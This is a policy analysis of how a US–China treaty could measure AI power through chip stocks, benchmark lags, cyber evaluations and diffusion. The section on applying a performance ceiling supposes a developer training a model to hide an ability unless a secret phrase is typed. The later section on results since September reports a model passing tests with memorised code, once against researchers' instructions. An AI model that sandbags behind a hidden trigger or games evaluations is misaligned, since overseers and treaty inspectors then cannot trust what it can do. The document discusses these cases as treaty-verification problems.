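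ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is well within this range but only weakly confirms it, because ChinaTalk started from an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI based its resale method on the same work. A single new case can also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

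Trade records provide a more independent check on one smuggling route. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese customs evidently recorded these servers, so Epoch AI's customs-based count probably includes some smuggled chips.

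The uncertainty would affect a treaty's baseline, the stock that each side declares at the start. Epoch AI estimates China's legal imports and domestic production at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. With smuggled chips, the true stock could be from 1.5 to 2.8 million. If China declared 1.6 million, its official figure, an American negotiator could not tell from outside estimates whether the declaration was complete or left out more than a million.

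Suppose China declared only the 1.2 million and held another 660,000 in secret. A proportional cut of one half would reduce the declared chips to 600,000 but leave China with 1.26 million in total, a real cut of about one third. The same number of hidden chips would be less than 5% of the American stock. Even if China intended to comply, it would have a reason to leave out smuggled chips, since a full list might show Washington which companies had bought them. Inspectors could narrow the range, but they would need access to data centres that neither country now grants.

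### Where new chips come from

The stock of AI chips is growing so fast that the choice of baseline date could matter more than errors in estimating the baseline. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. It expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Even with Huawei at the top of Epoch AI's range and Nvidia at the bottom, the share is only 6%.

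Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia (1.5 million against 5.9 million), and each one is much slower. Huawei's newest processor, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. American export controls keep Huawei's Chinese manufacturer from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, so Huawei can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia.

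Memory limits how many AI chips China can make. AI processors generally need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data moves between them quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make this year, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory that a Chinese company can supply, and only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.

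If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its output after that would depend on how quickly Chinese memory factories expand. In an optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still far fewer than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* found a similar trend. Using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei, it put the company at 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

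The gap also shows in individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Moving fans on the cooling towers show when a building has started running, and the cooling equipment indicates how much power its chips use. The site had about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Two years earlier, 81,000 would have roughly matched the world's largest, Google's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, which Epoch AI put at 80,000.

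Sales of Nvidia chips could change China's position much faster than its own factories could, but those sales have stopped and started as both governments changed their rules. The United States restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the chip. In May 2026, Washington approved sales of the more powerful H200 to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled while the buyers waited for clearance from Beijing, Forkast reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Chinese companies could still buy the H200 under licence in November, but that does not show that many have arrived.

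CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double the stock China now has at home, measured in H100-equivalents.

Without such sales, China's share will probably shrink. Huawei's output for 2026 would raise China's stock from 1.9 million to about 2.8 million, while Nvidia's shipments alone would raise the world total from 20 million to 43 million. China's share would fall from nearly 10% to about 6% in one year, although smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers would make the decline smaller. If a limit fixed the ratio between the two stocks, China would therefore want an early baseline date and the United States would want a late one.

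### Owner, host or user

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates this rented compute at 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and it is the least certain part of the newsletter's total. The largest unknown is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

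If Oracle owns a chip in Malaysia and ByteDance trains a model on it, the chip is American by owner, Malaysian by host and Chinese by user. Epoch AI's ownership count assigns it to Oracle and its customs-based count assigns it to Malaysia, so neither includes it in China's total. Including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises China's share to about 14% and, assuming a US share of 72%, reduces the American lead from roughly 7:1 to 5:1. The lead is about 14:1 if chips are counted by owner and smuggled chips are excluded.

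Each rule would open a different way around a limit. If chips counted only for their owner, Chinese companies could stay under a cap and rent as many as they liked. If they counted only for the host country, American companies could avoid the cap by building new data centres in the Gulf or Europe. A rule based on users would come closest to measuring what each country can do with AI, but it would require cloud companies to disclose their customers, who can change from week to week.

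A rented chip is also worth less to a government than one inside its borders, because the owner or the American government can cut off access in a crisis. Washington's November rules cover such rentals, so ChinaTalk's estimate may already be out of date. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel, but this objection seems weak. Training needs very fast links between the chips inside a data centre, while the developer can send instructions from another continent over a slower connection. Rules against moving Chinese data abroad are probably a greater obstacle.

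The parties could count a chip against a country if that country's companies owned, hosted or used it. Oracle's Malaysian chip would then count against both the United States and China. This would close the easiest ways around the limit, but it would also give both sides a reason to end such rentals, which would hurt China more.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

All these comparisons use a unit that measures only peak arithmetic speed. That is a fair first approximation for training, but it overstates the performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's. Huawei's software is less mature, so developers get a smaller share of the peak speed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

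For inference, the unit can be badly misleading. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. A model with 32 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, requires reading 32 gigabytes. The better version of the Ascend 950 reads 4 terabytes per second, so this takes 8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. If it served a single user, the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, but memory speed still determines much of the performance.

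Nvidia kept the H20's arithmetic slow to comply with American rules but gave it fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed. According to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a model. If each H20 counted as one H100, the stock inside China would rise from about 1.8 million to 3.1 million H100-equivalents. American chips would need a new rating too, so China's share would not rise by the same proportion.

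Huawei also compares better with Nvidia in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, than in arithmetic speed. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2026 would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in arithmetic speed but 1.4% in bandwidth. By 2028 the figures would be about 1% and 3.2%. The American lead is enormous by either measure, but China's chips would count for about three times as much relative to America's under a treaty that measured bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed.

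In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long, multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Agentic inference capacity per unit of compute therefore rose about 1.8-fold.

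A freeze in H100-equivalents would still allow some of this growth. A company could replace old chips with new ones that have the same total arithmetic speed and run more agents. American companies would benefit more, because they can buy the newest Nvidia chips. Counting inference performance instead would prevent this, but the result depends on the workload that evaluators assume, including task length and how quickly the user wants an answer. By contrast, manufacturers publish the arithmetic speed of each chip.

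### Three limits at 72 to 10

The table uses the customs-based shares to show what different limits would do. It divides the world's stock into 100 units of about 200,000 H100-equivalents each, of which the United States has 72 and China 10. The annual additions are invented for illustration.

| Limit | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 72 | 10 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Ceiling of 10 each | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
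| Ceiling of 72 each, once China reaches it | 72 | 72 | 1 to 1 |
| New chips at 7.2 and 1 a year, after five years | 108 | 15 | 7.2 to 1 |
| New chips at 10 a year each, after five years | 122 | 60 | 2 to 1 |

China would object to a freeze because it would make a sevenfold disadvantage permanent and leave the country's expanding memory factories with no use in AI for their output. The objection is weakened by current production trends, which would lower China's share further even without a freeze. American cloud companies would object because they would lose far more in absolute terms. If both stocks would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in the following year, the freeze would deprive the United States of 115 units and China of 16. Washington would also worry that China's stock was really 12 or 14 units rather than 10.

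The United States would almost certainly reject a ceiling of 10, which would require it to scrap or disable 86% of its chips while China gave up none. A ceiling of 72 would be easier for it to accept at first. China would have the right to add 62 units, or about 12 million H100-equivalents, but that would take more than a decade at the output Epoch AI projects for Huawei in 2028 using only Chinese memory. China could therefore object that this right meant little unless the United States also relaxed its export controls. The United States would worry instead that Huawei could close the gap in about a year, as it could in the optimistic projection for 2030.

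A cap on new production would have to count chips by who buys them. Nvidia's processors are made in Taiwan, so a cap on factories inside the two countries would restrict Huawei but miss most of the American supply. If the parties split new chips 72 to 10, both stocks could keep growing, but the ratio between them would stay the same. China would object to this for the same reason it would object to a freeze. If the cap were generous, China would also need imports to use its full allowance. For example, if 23 million H100-equivalents went to the United States, China could add 3.2 million, more than three times what Huawei will make this year.

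A cap that let both countries add the same amount of computing power each year would favour China. If each added 10 units a year, the American lead would fall to about 2 to 1 after five years. China would need to obtain 2 million H100-equivalents annually to do this, and Huawei now makes less than half of that. The lead would eventually disappear because chips wear out or become obsolete. If chips last six years, as CAICT assumes for servers, each country would end up with 60 units regardless of where it started. The United States would therefore have good reason to treat such a cap as an equal limit on total stocks that takes effect six years late.

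## How far apart are the best models?

The best Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones than the sevenfold gap in chips would suggest. But estimates from 2026 range from a gap of a few percent to a lag of most of a year, and two of the estimates that differ most are for the same model. Much of the disagreement comes from which tasks evaluators choose and how they turn scores into a single number.

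### What a gap of a few percent means

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, put the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of the votes is

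P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The American lead was 39 points, which means voters would prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56% of comparisons.

The 2.7% means very little. It is 39 points divided by a rating of around 1,450, but the formula for expected votes uses only the difference between ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the expected votes would stay the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

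A 56–44 split in votes suggests that ordinary users would hardly notice which country's model they had. It is weaker evidence of how the models compare on difficult or dangerous tasks. Both models can answer many everyday questions well, so voters choose partly on style, and few voters can check a long proof or program.

Other percentages in the news are no easier to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that China's shortfall fell from 9% in May to a record low of 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Seven weeks later, the best American model scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model scored 47, or 28% less, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's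 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American models explain some of the increase from 3% to 28%, but most of it probably comes from the tests, because the gap has to be small when both models score close to full marks.

### How CAISI measures ability

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

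CAISI adapts item response theory, a statistical method for grading exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

CAISI records which models solved which tasks, then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit these results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. This method lets CAISI compare models that were tested on different tasks. Its May chart drew on 35 models and 16 benchmarks, or sets of tasks, although DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested on only nine of the benchmarks.

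CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of success. (A model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of 28. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If the two margins are independent, the factor is between about 11 and 18.

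The effect on success rates depends on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 61% chance of solving it. If DeepSeek's rate is 50%, GPT-5.5's is 93%. If DeepSeek's rate is 95%, GPT-5.5's is 99.6%, so a simple comparison of scores would show a gap of less than five points.

CAISI's results for seven of the nine benchmarks show the same pattern.

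| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
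| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |

Held-out tests use tasks that the evaluators keep private. Public tests' questions and answers circulate online, so they can end up in a model's training data and raise its score without making it more capable. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the held-out PortBench. Exposure to the public test may explain the difference, but OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini fell by almost the same amount, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from weak ones. Moreover, the largest gap in the table is on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond.

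DeepSeek reached its more flattering result by reporting different benchmarks, on which V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI puts Opus 4.6 almost 200 points higher, or about three times the odds. Z.ai similarly placed the coding ability of GLM-5.2, released in June, between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports PortBench scores of 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. A developer can get such a difference without cheating, by choosing from dozens of public tests and reporting those on which its model does well.

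CAISI's own total also depends on its choices. It gives equal weight to five fields, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the nine benchmarks that tests abstract reasoning. That test, one of DeepSeek's worst results, therefore counts three times as much as each of the three mathematics tests. In its formula, CAISI also assumes that GPT-5.5's advantage multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. But the two models tied on one mathematics competition and were 39 percentage points apart on the hacking challenges, so neither "14 times" nor "eight months" describes every field.

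### From scores to months

Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have lagged American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's Capabilities Index in that period was American. Converting scores to months is hard because developers release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to measure the lag. An evaluator can count from the first American model that scored higher than the Chinese one, which tends to understate the lag, or from the last frontier model that scored lower, which tends to overstate it. The evaluator can also fit a line through the frontier models' scores and find the date when it reached the Chinese score. The table applies all three methods to scores that Epoch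 AI published in September 2026.

| Chinese model | Score | Lag from next model above | Lag from last model below | Lag from trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 1.1 months | 4.3 months | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 149.2 | 8.5 months | 10.4 months | 9.2 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 157.3 | 4.4 months | 5.3 months | 5.1 months |

For DeepSeek-R1, the choice of rule changes the lag by a factor of four. OpenAI had released o1, which scored three points higher, only five weeks before R1, but the previous frontier model dated from September 2024. DeepSeek V4 Pro is well behind under every rule, but its score is uncertain by about two points in either direction. Because of that uncertainty alone, the lag could be anywhere from five to ten months even under the first rule.

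A lag in months can also stay constant while the gap in ability grows. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before developers introduced reasoning models and by 14 points a year afterwards. Seven months of progress was therefore about 3.5 points in 2023 and is about 8 points now. In a separate comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points but an average lag of only four months since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The measured lag is shorter because American scores rise in jumps, so a Chinese model that scores just below a recent American release is counted as almost as new.

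The published lags also understate how far behind a follower is between releases, because they are measured on the day a model comes out. Under the first rule, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on 16 July. If no Chinese developer had released a better model by the end of September, China's best model would by then have been nearly seven months behind.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

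Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July prompted the strongest claims that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

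Writers who looked at a wider set of results were less impressed. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi called it a very good model but put it at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. One reason for caution was that Moonshot reported its benchmark results at maximum effort, where K3 typically used far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did in similar tests. Epoch AI's scores suggest a lag near the lower end of that range. On the same scale, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 in April, so Moonshot gained more than 6 points in three months. The best American models took more than five months to gain that much at their average pace.

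The most detailed public assessment concerned hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release.

One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent faults in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model receives a known fault and tries to build an attack from it. It scores for each stage it completes, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, which amounts to taking control of the target. Kimi K3 completed 32% of the stages overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it didn't reach the last stage on any of the 41 faults. The leading models reached it on an average of 20.

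The other part was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven out of ten.

These results rule out parity in hacking, but they don't show precisely how large the lag is. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so even the completed attack shows only that the model could break into small, weakly protected systems.

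Other cyber tests from the same period suggest that Chinese models were catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This comparison used 70 tests of specific skills, and the gap was somewhat longer in extended attacks (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* includes a set of long tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

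### Results since September

Newer American models seem to have lengthened the lag again. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The outlet expects the gap to grow to nine months as the United States tightens its chip rules and American companies make distillation harder. It also notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index and that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests. Some of the 18-point gap in November therefore comes from the new method.

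GLM-5.3 has had the most outside testing, with mixed results. In a test by the AI security company Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate evaluation and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12, although the scenarios were not identical. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted access to for fear of misuse.

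One security company's test even put a Chinese model first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported in November that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the faults that the Israeli firm A Security had planted in web applications. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, and the other four American models found fewer. A Security built the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. But it tested no Anthropic model, and it ran each model inside its own system of four cooperating agents. The result shows how well a model works in that system and is weaker evidence of what it could do alone.

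Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 succeeded on some tests partly by reproducing code from memory, which a grader who checked only the answers would have mistaken for skill. This problem affects many such tests. In an exercise on finding planted faults in open-source software, memorized code contributed to about 80% of the model's successes. In another exercise, the model used memorized code after the researchers had told it not to.

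| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months in hacking |
| July | thezvi | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| September | Epoch AI scores | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months, depending on the rule |
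| November | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Apart from DeepSeek's own figure, these estimates agree reasonably well. Most are consistent with a lag of four to eight months in general ability. The lag is shorter just after a strong Chinese release and longer after an American one, and there is hardly any in some kinds of mathematics and coding.

### An American agency as examiner

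China has reasons to distrust CAISI. The agency is part of the US Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls on chips. A long Chinese lag would suggest the controls work, and a short one could justify tightening them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI likely has its own political agenda. The article also disputes the widening gap in CAISI's chart, because Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady gap.

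CAISI's evaluations have sometimes covered more than ability. Its late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also measured how often the model agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points (about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English). Censorship is a reasonable subject for a study, but including it in a report on a competitor's abilities makes CAISI look less neutral. Outsiders also can't repeat the whole evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, because two of the nine benchmarks are not public, so a government without access to them has to trust CAISI's results.

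Most of the support for CAISI's figure comes from other organizations' results. Epoch AI is private and uses a different method, and its data put DeepSeek V4 Pro 8.5 months behind on the most lenient of the three rules. AISI's tests of specific hacking skills placed the model between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, American models released about eight and five months before it. AISI is part of the British government, a close American ally, so Chinese officials would find its results less persuasive than Epoch AI's.

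CAISI also took some precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek's model on rented servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. For the mathematics tests, it gave GLM-5.2 Z.ai's own instructions, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

The agency has not always found a large American lead. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as an American model released four months earlier. An agency that wanted only to show China falling behind would have had little reason to publish those results. The drop in the estimated American lead from eight months to six may exaggerate China's progress, because the later assessment no longer included ARC-AGI-2.

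The disagreement over whether the gap is widening may be partly about whether it is measured in months or in ability. CAISI plots ability, and if progress speeds up, a steady lag in months becomes a growing gap in ability. This doesn't fully answer The Decoder, because Artificial Analysis also reports scores rather than months, though its scores come from different tests and use a different scale.

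### The case for a performance ceiling

A ceiling on performance would come closest to limiting what governments fear. An American official worried about Chinese cyberattacks cares much more about whether a model can take control of a computer than about how many operations it took to train. A performance ceiling would also avoid the main flaw of a compute cap, which can block a mediocre model and allow a better one.

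The choice of test would determine which country's models reached the limit first. A ban on any model that achieved code execution on even one of ExploitBench's 41 faults would have applied in July to the leading American models but not to Kimi K3. Kimi K3 would have been among the first models to exceed a limit based on Arena's ranking for front-end coding. A ceiling on general ability, set at Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index, would have ruled out eight American models released by mid-August and no Chinese ones.

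A narrow ceiling could also limit models' ability to hack or help with biological weapons while leaving them free to improve at mathematics or medicine. But dangerous and useful abilities overlap. A model that is good at finding faults in software can repair them as well as exploit them, so a strict limit on attack would also leave both countries less able to defend their software.

### Why a ceiling is hard to apply

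Nobody knows how well a model will perform until a developer has trained it. Kimi K3 scored more than 6 points higher than Kimi K2.6, a jump that could have taken Moonshot from well below a ceiling to well above it in a single release. Developers could test partly trained models and stop before they crossed the ceiling, but later training can add abilities that the early versions lacked. If a finished model exceeded the ceiling, the parties would have to decide whether the developer must delete it or could keep it under guard.

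Any test of an open-weight model would have to come before its weights are published, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Z.ai set a modest precedent in August. It delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the model's release. The British and American testers published their assessment within that time, but it covered only hacking and only part of their usual tests.

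The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, testers would miss the ability 73% of the time with three attempts and 35% of the time with ten. More tokens, better instructions or a system of cooperating agents can also raise a model's results after the official test. A model could therefore pass and still have the forbidden ability.

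Measurement error is large compared with the gap between the countries. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 spans 6.5 points, from 159.3 to 165.8, which is about as much as the frontier rises in five and a half months. If the ceiling were 162, neither side could say with confidence whether the model broke it. A safety margin would help, but one wide enough to remove most doubtful cases would set a developer back several months.

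A ceiling would also change the developers' incentives. DeepSeek and Z.ai now benefit from high scores, and their own figures made their models look more advanced than CAISI's figures did. Under a ceiling, every developer near the limit would benefit from a low score. It could train a model to fail particular tasks unless the user typed a secret phrase, and an inspector who tested the model without the phrase would score it below the limit. Inspectors could retrain the model on those tasks to see whether the ability returned quickly, but they would need much deeper access than ordinary users have.

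Tests of public models miss the models that developers withhold from the public. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the restricted Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, while the best public American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The American lead was 36 percentage points with Mythos Preview included, but only 20 among public models. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, published estimates of China's lag are too low.

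A ceiling that applied only to released models would leave both countries free to build stronger ones for their armed forces or for AI research. To cover those models too, each side would first have to detect them, and the clearest sign of a secret model would probably be the large amount of computing power used to train it.

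## Does wide use measure AI power better?

Chips and test scores are measures of what a country could do with AI. Even a country with the best model gains little if few of its companies, laboratories and armed forces use it, so one could argue that a treaty should measure how widely AI is used instead. This argument comes mostly from economic history.

### Inventors and adopters

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends more on the spread of a general-purpose technology than on its invention. A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computers, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other advances more valuable. Ding disputes the common view that power goes to whichever country dominates innovation in a few fast-growing industries.

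In his account, Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because it trained many engineers, some through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, who could put machines to work in many kinds of factory. In the late 19th century, Germany was famous for its chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries and overtook Britain. It did so even though American firms had pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through the American economy, where productivity boomed in the 1990s.

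Ding thinks the United States is also better placed to spread AI, because it has a wider base of people with the necessary engineering skills. He criticizes Washington for focusing on keeping inventions from leaking to China. If he is right, a cap on frontier training would change the long-run balance of power little as long as both countries could still obtain good models.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), by Drezner, Wei and colleagues, contains four reviews of the book and a reply from Ding. Daniel Drezner objected that analysts can recognize a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that few politicians will plan for a shift in power that takes decades. Ding replied that analysts can use patent records to identify candidates earlier, because the vocabulary of such a technology appears in patents from many fields. David Kang noted that China has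 four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy is about 65% as large as America's, whereas Japan's reached 71% in the early 1990s.

The main difficulty in applying the theory to AI is speed. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and so drives its own spread. If AI systems can fit AI into a business, a country needs fewer trained engineers, and the American advantage that Ding describes matters less. AI could also speed up AI research, which would give the country with the most advanced AI an advantage before diffusion had time to matter.

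How much the leader gains depends on how strongly better models accelerate research. Suppose one country's models are 10% better than the other's by some measure. If the speed of improvement rises in proportion to quality, the leader stays 10% ahead while both improve. If it rises more than proportionally, the leader pulls away, and a rival with excellent engineers and slightly worse models never catches up. If it rises less than proportionally, the gap closes. Which case applies is not settled. Distillation and published research help the follower, while the need for chips to run experiments helps the United States.

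AI is spreading faster than the technologies in Ding's historical cases. Epoch AI (2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Faster diffusion means that wide use affects national power sooner, which supports Ding, but it also gives a country that adopts AI slowly less time to catch up.

### More agents from the same model

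A lead in chips could become a lead in use even if both countries had equally good models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization, compares AI systems to "virtual employees" who do the work of remote colleagues. The number that an economy can employ depends on its computing power. With roughly ten times China's compute, the commentary argues, the United States could put proportionally more of them to work in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. (The commentary's own chart gives the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, which is closer to six times.)

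These virtual employees are now usually called agents, meaning running copies of a model that carry out tasks. A simple formula gives their number:

number of agents = chip stock × share of chips used for inference ÷ chips needed per agent

If the United States has 7.2 times as many chips as China, and both countries have equal models and use the same share of their chips for inference, the United States runs 7.2 times as many agents. If China's model needs only a third as much compute per task as the American one, each Chinese chip does three times as much work, and the ratio of agents falls to 2.4 to 1.

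Prices suggest that a difference of this size is possible. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) cites Artificial Analysis figures of $0.04 to $0.50 per task for Chinese models, $1 to $2 for high-end GPT models and $2 to $4 for Claude. But prices include profit, and some of the cheap models are weaker. If a model fails half its tasks and has to retry them, much of the saving disappears.

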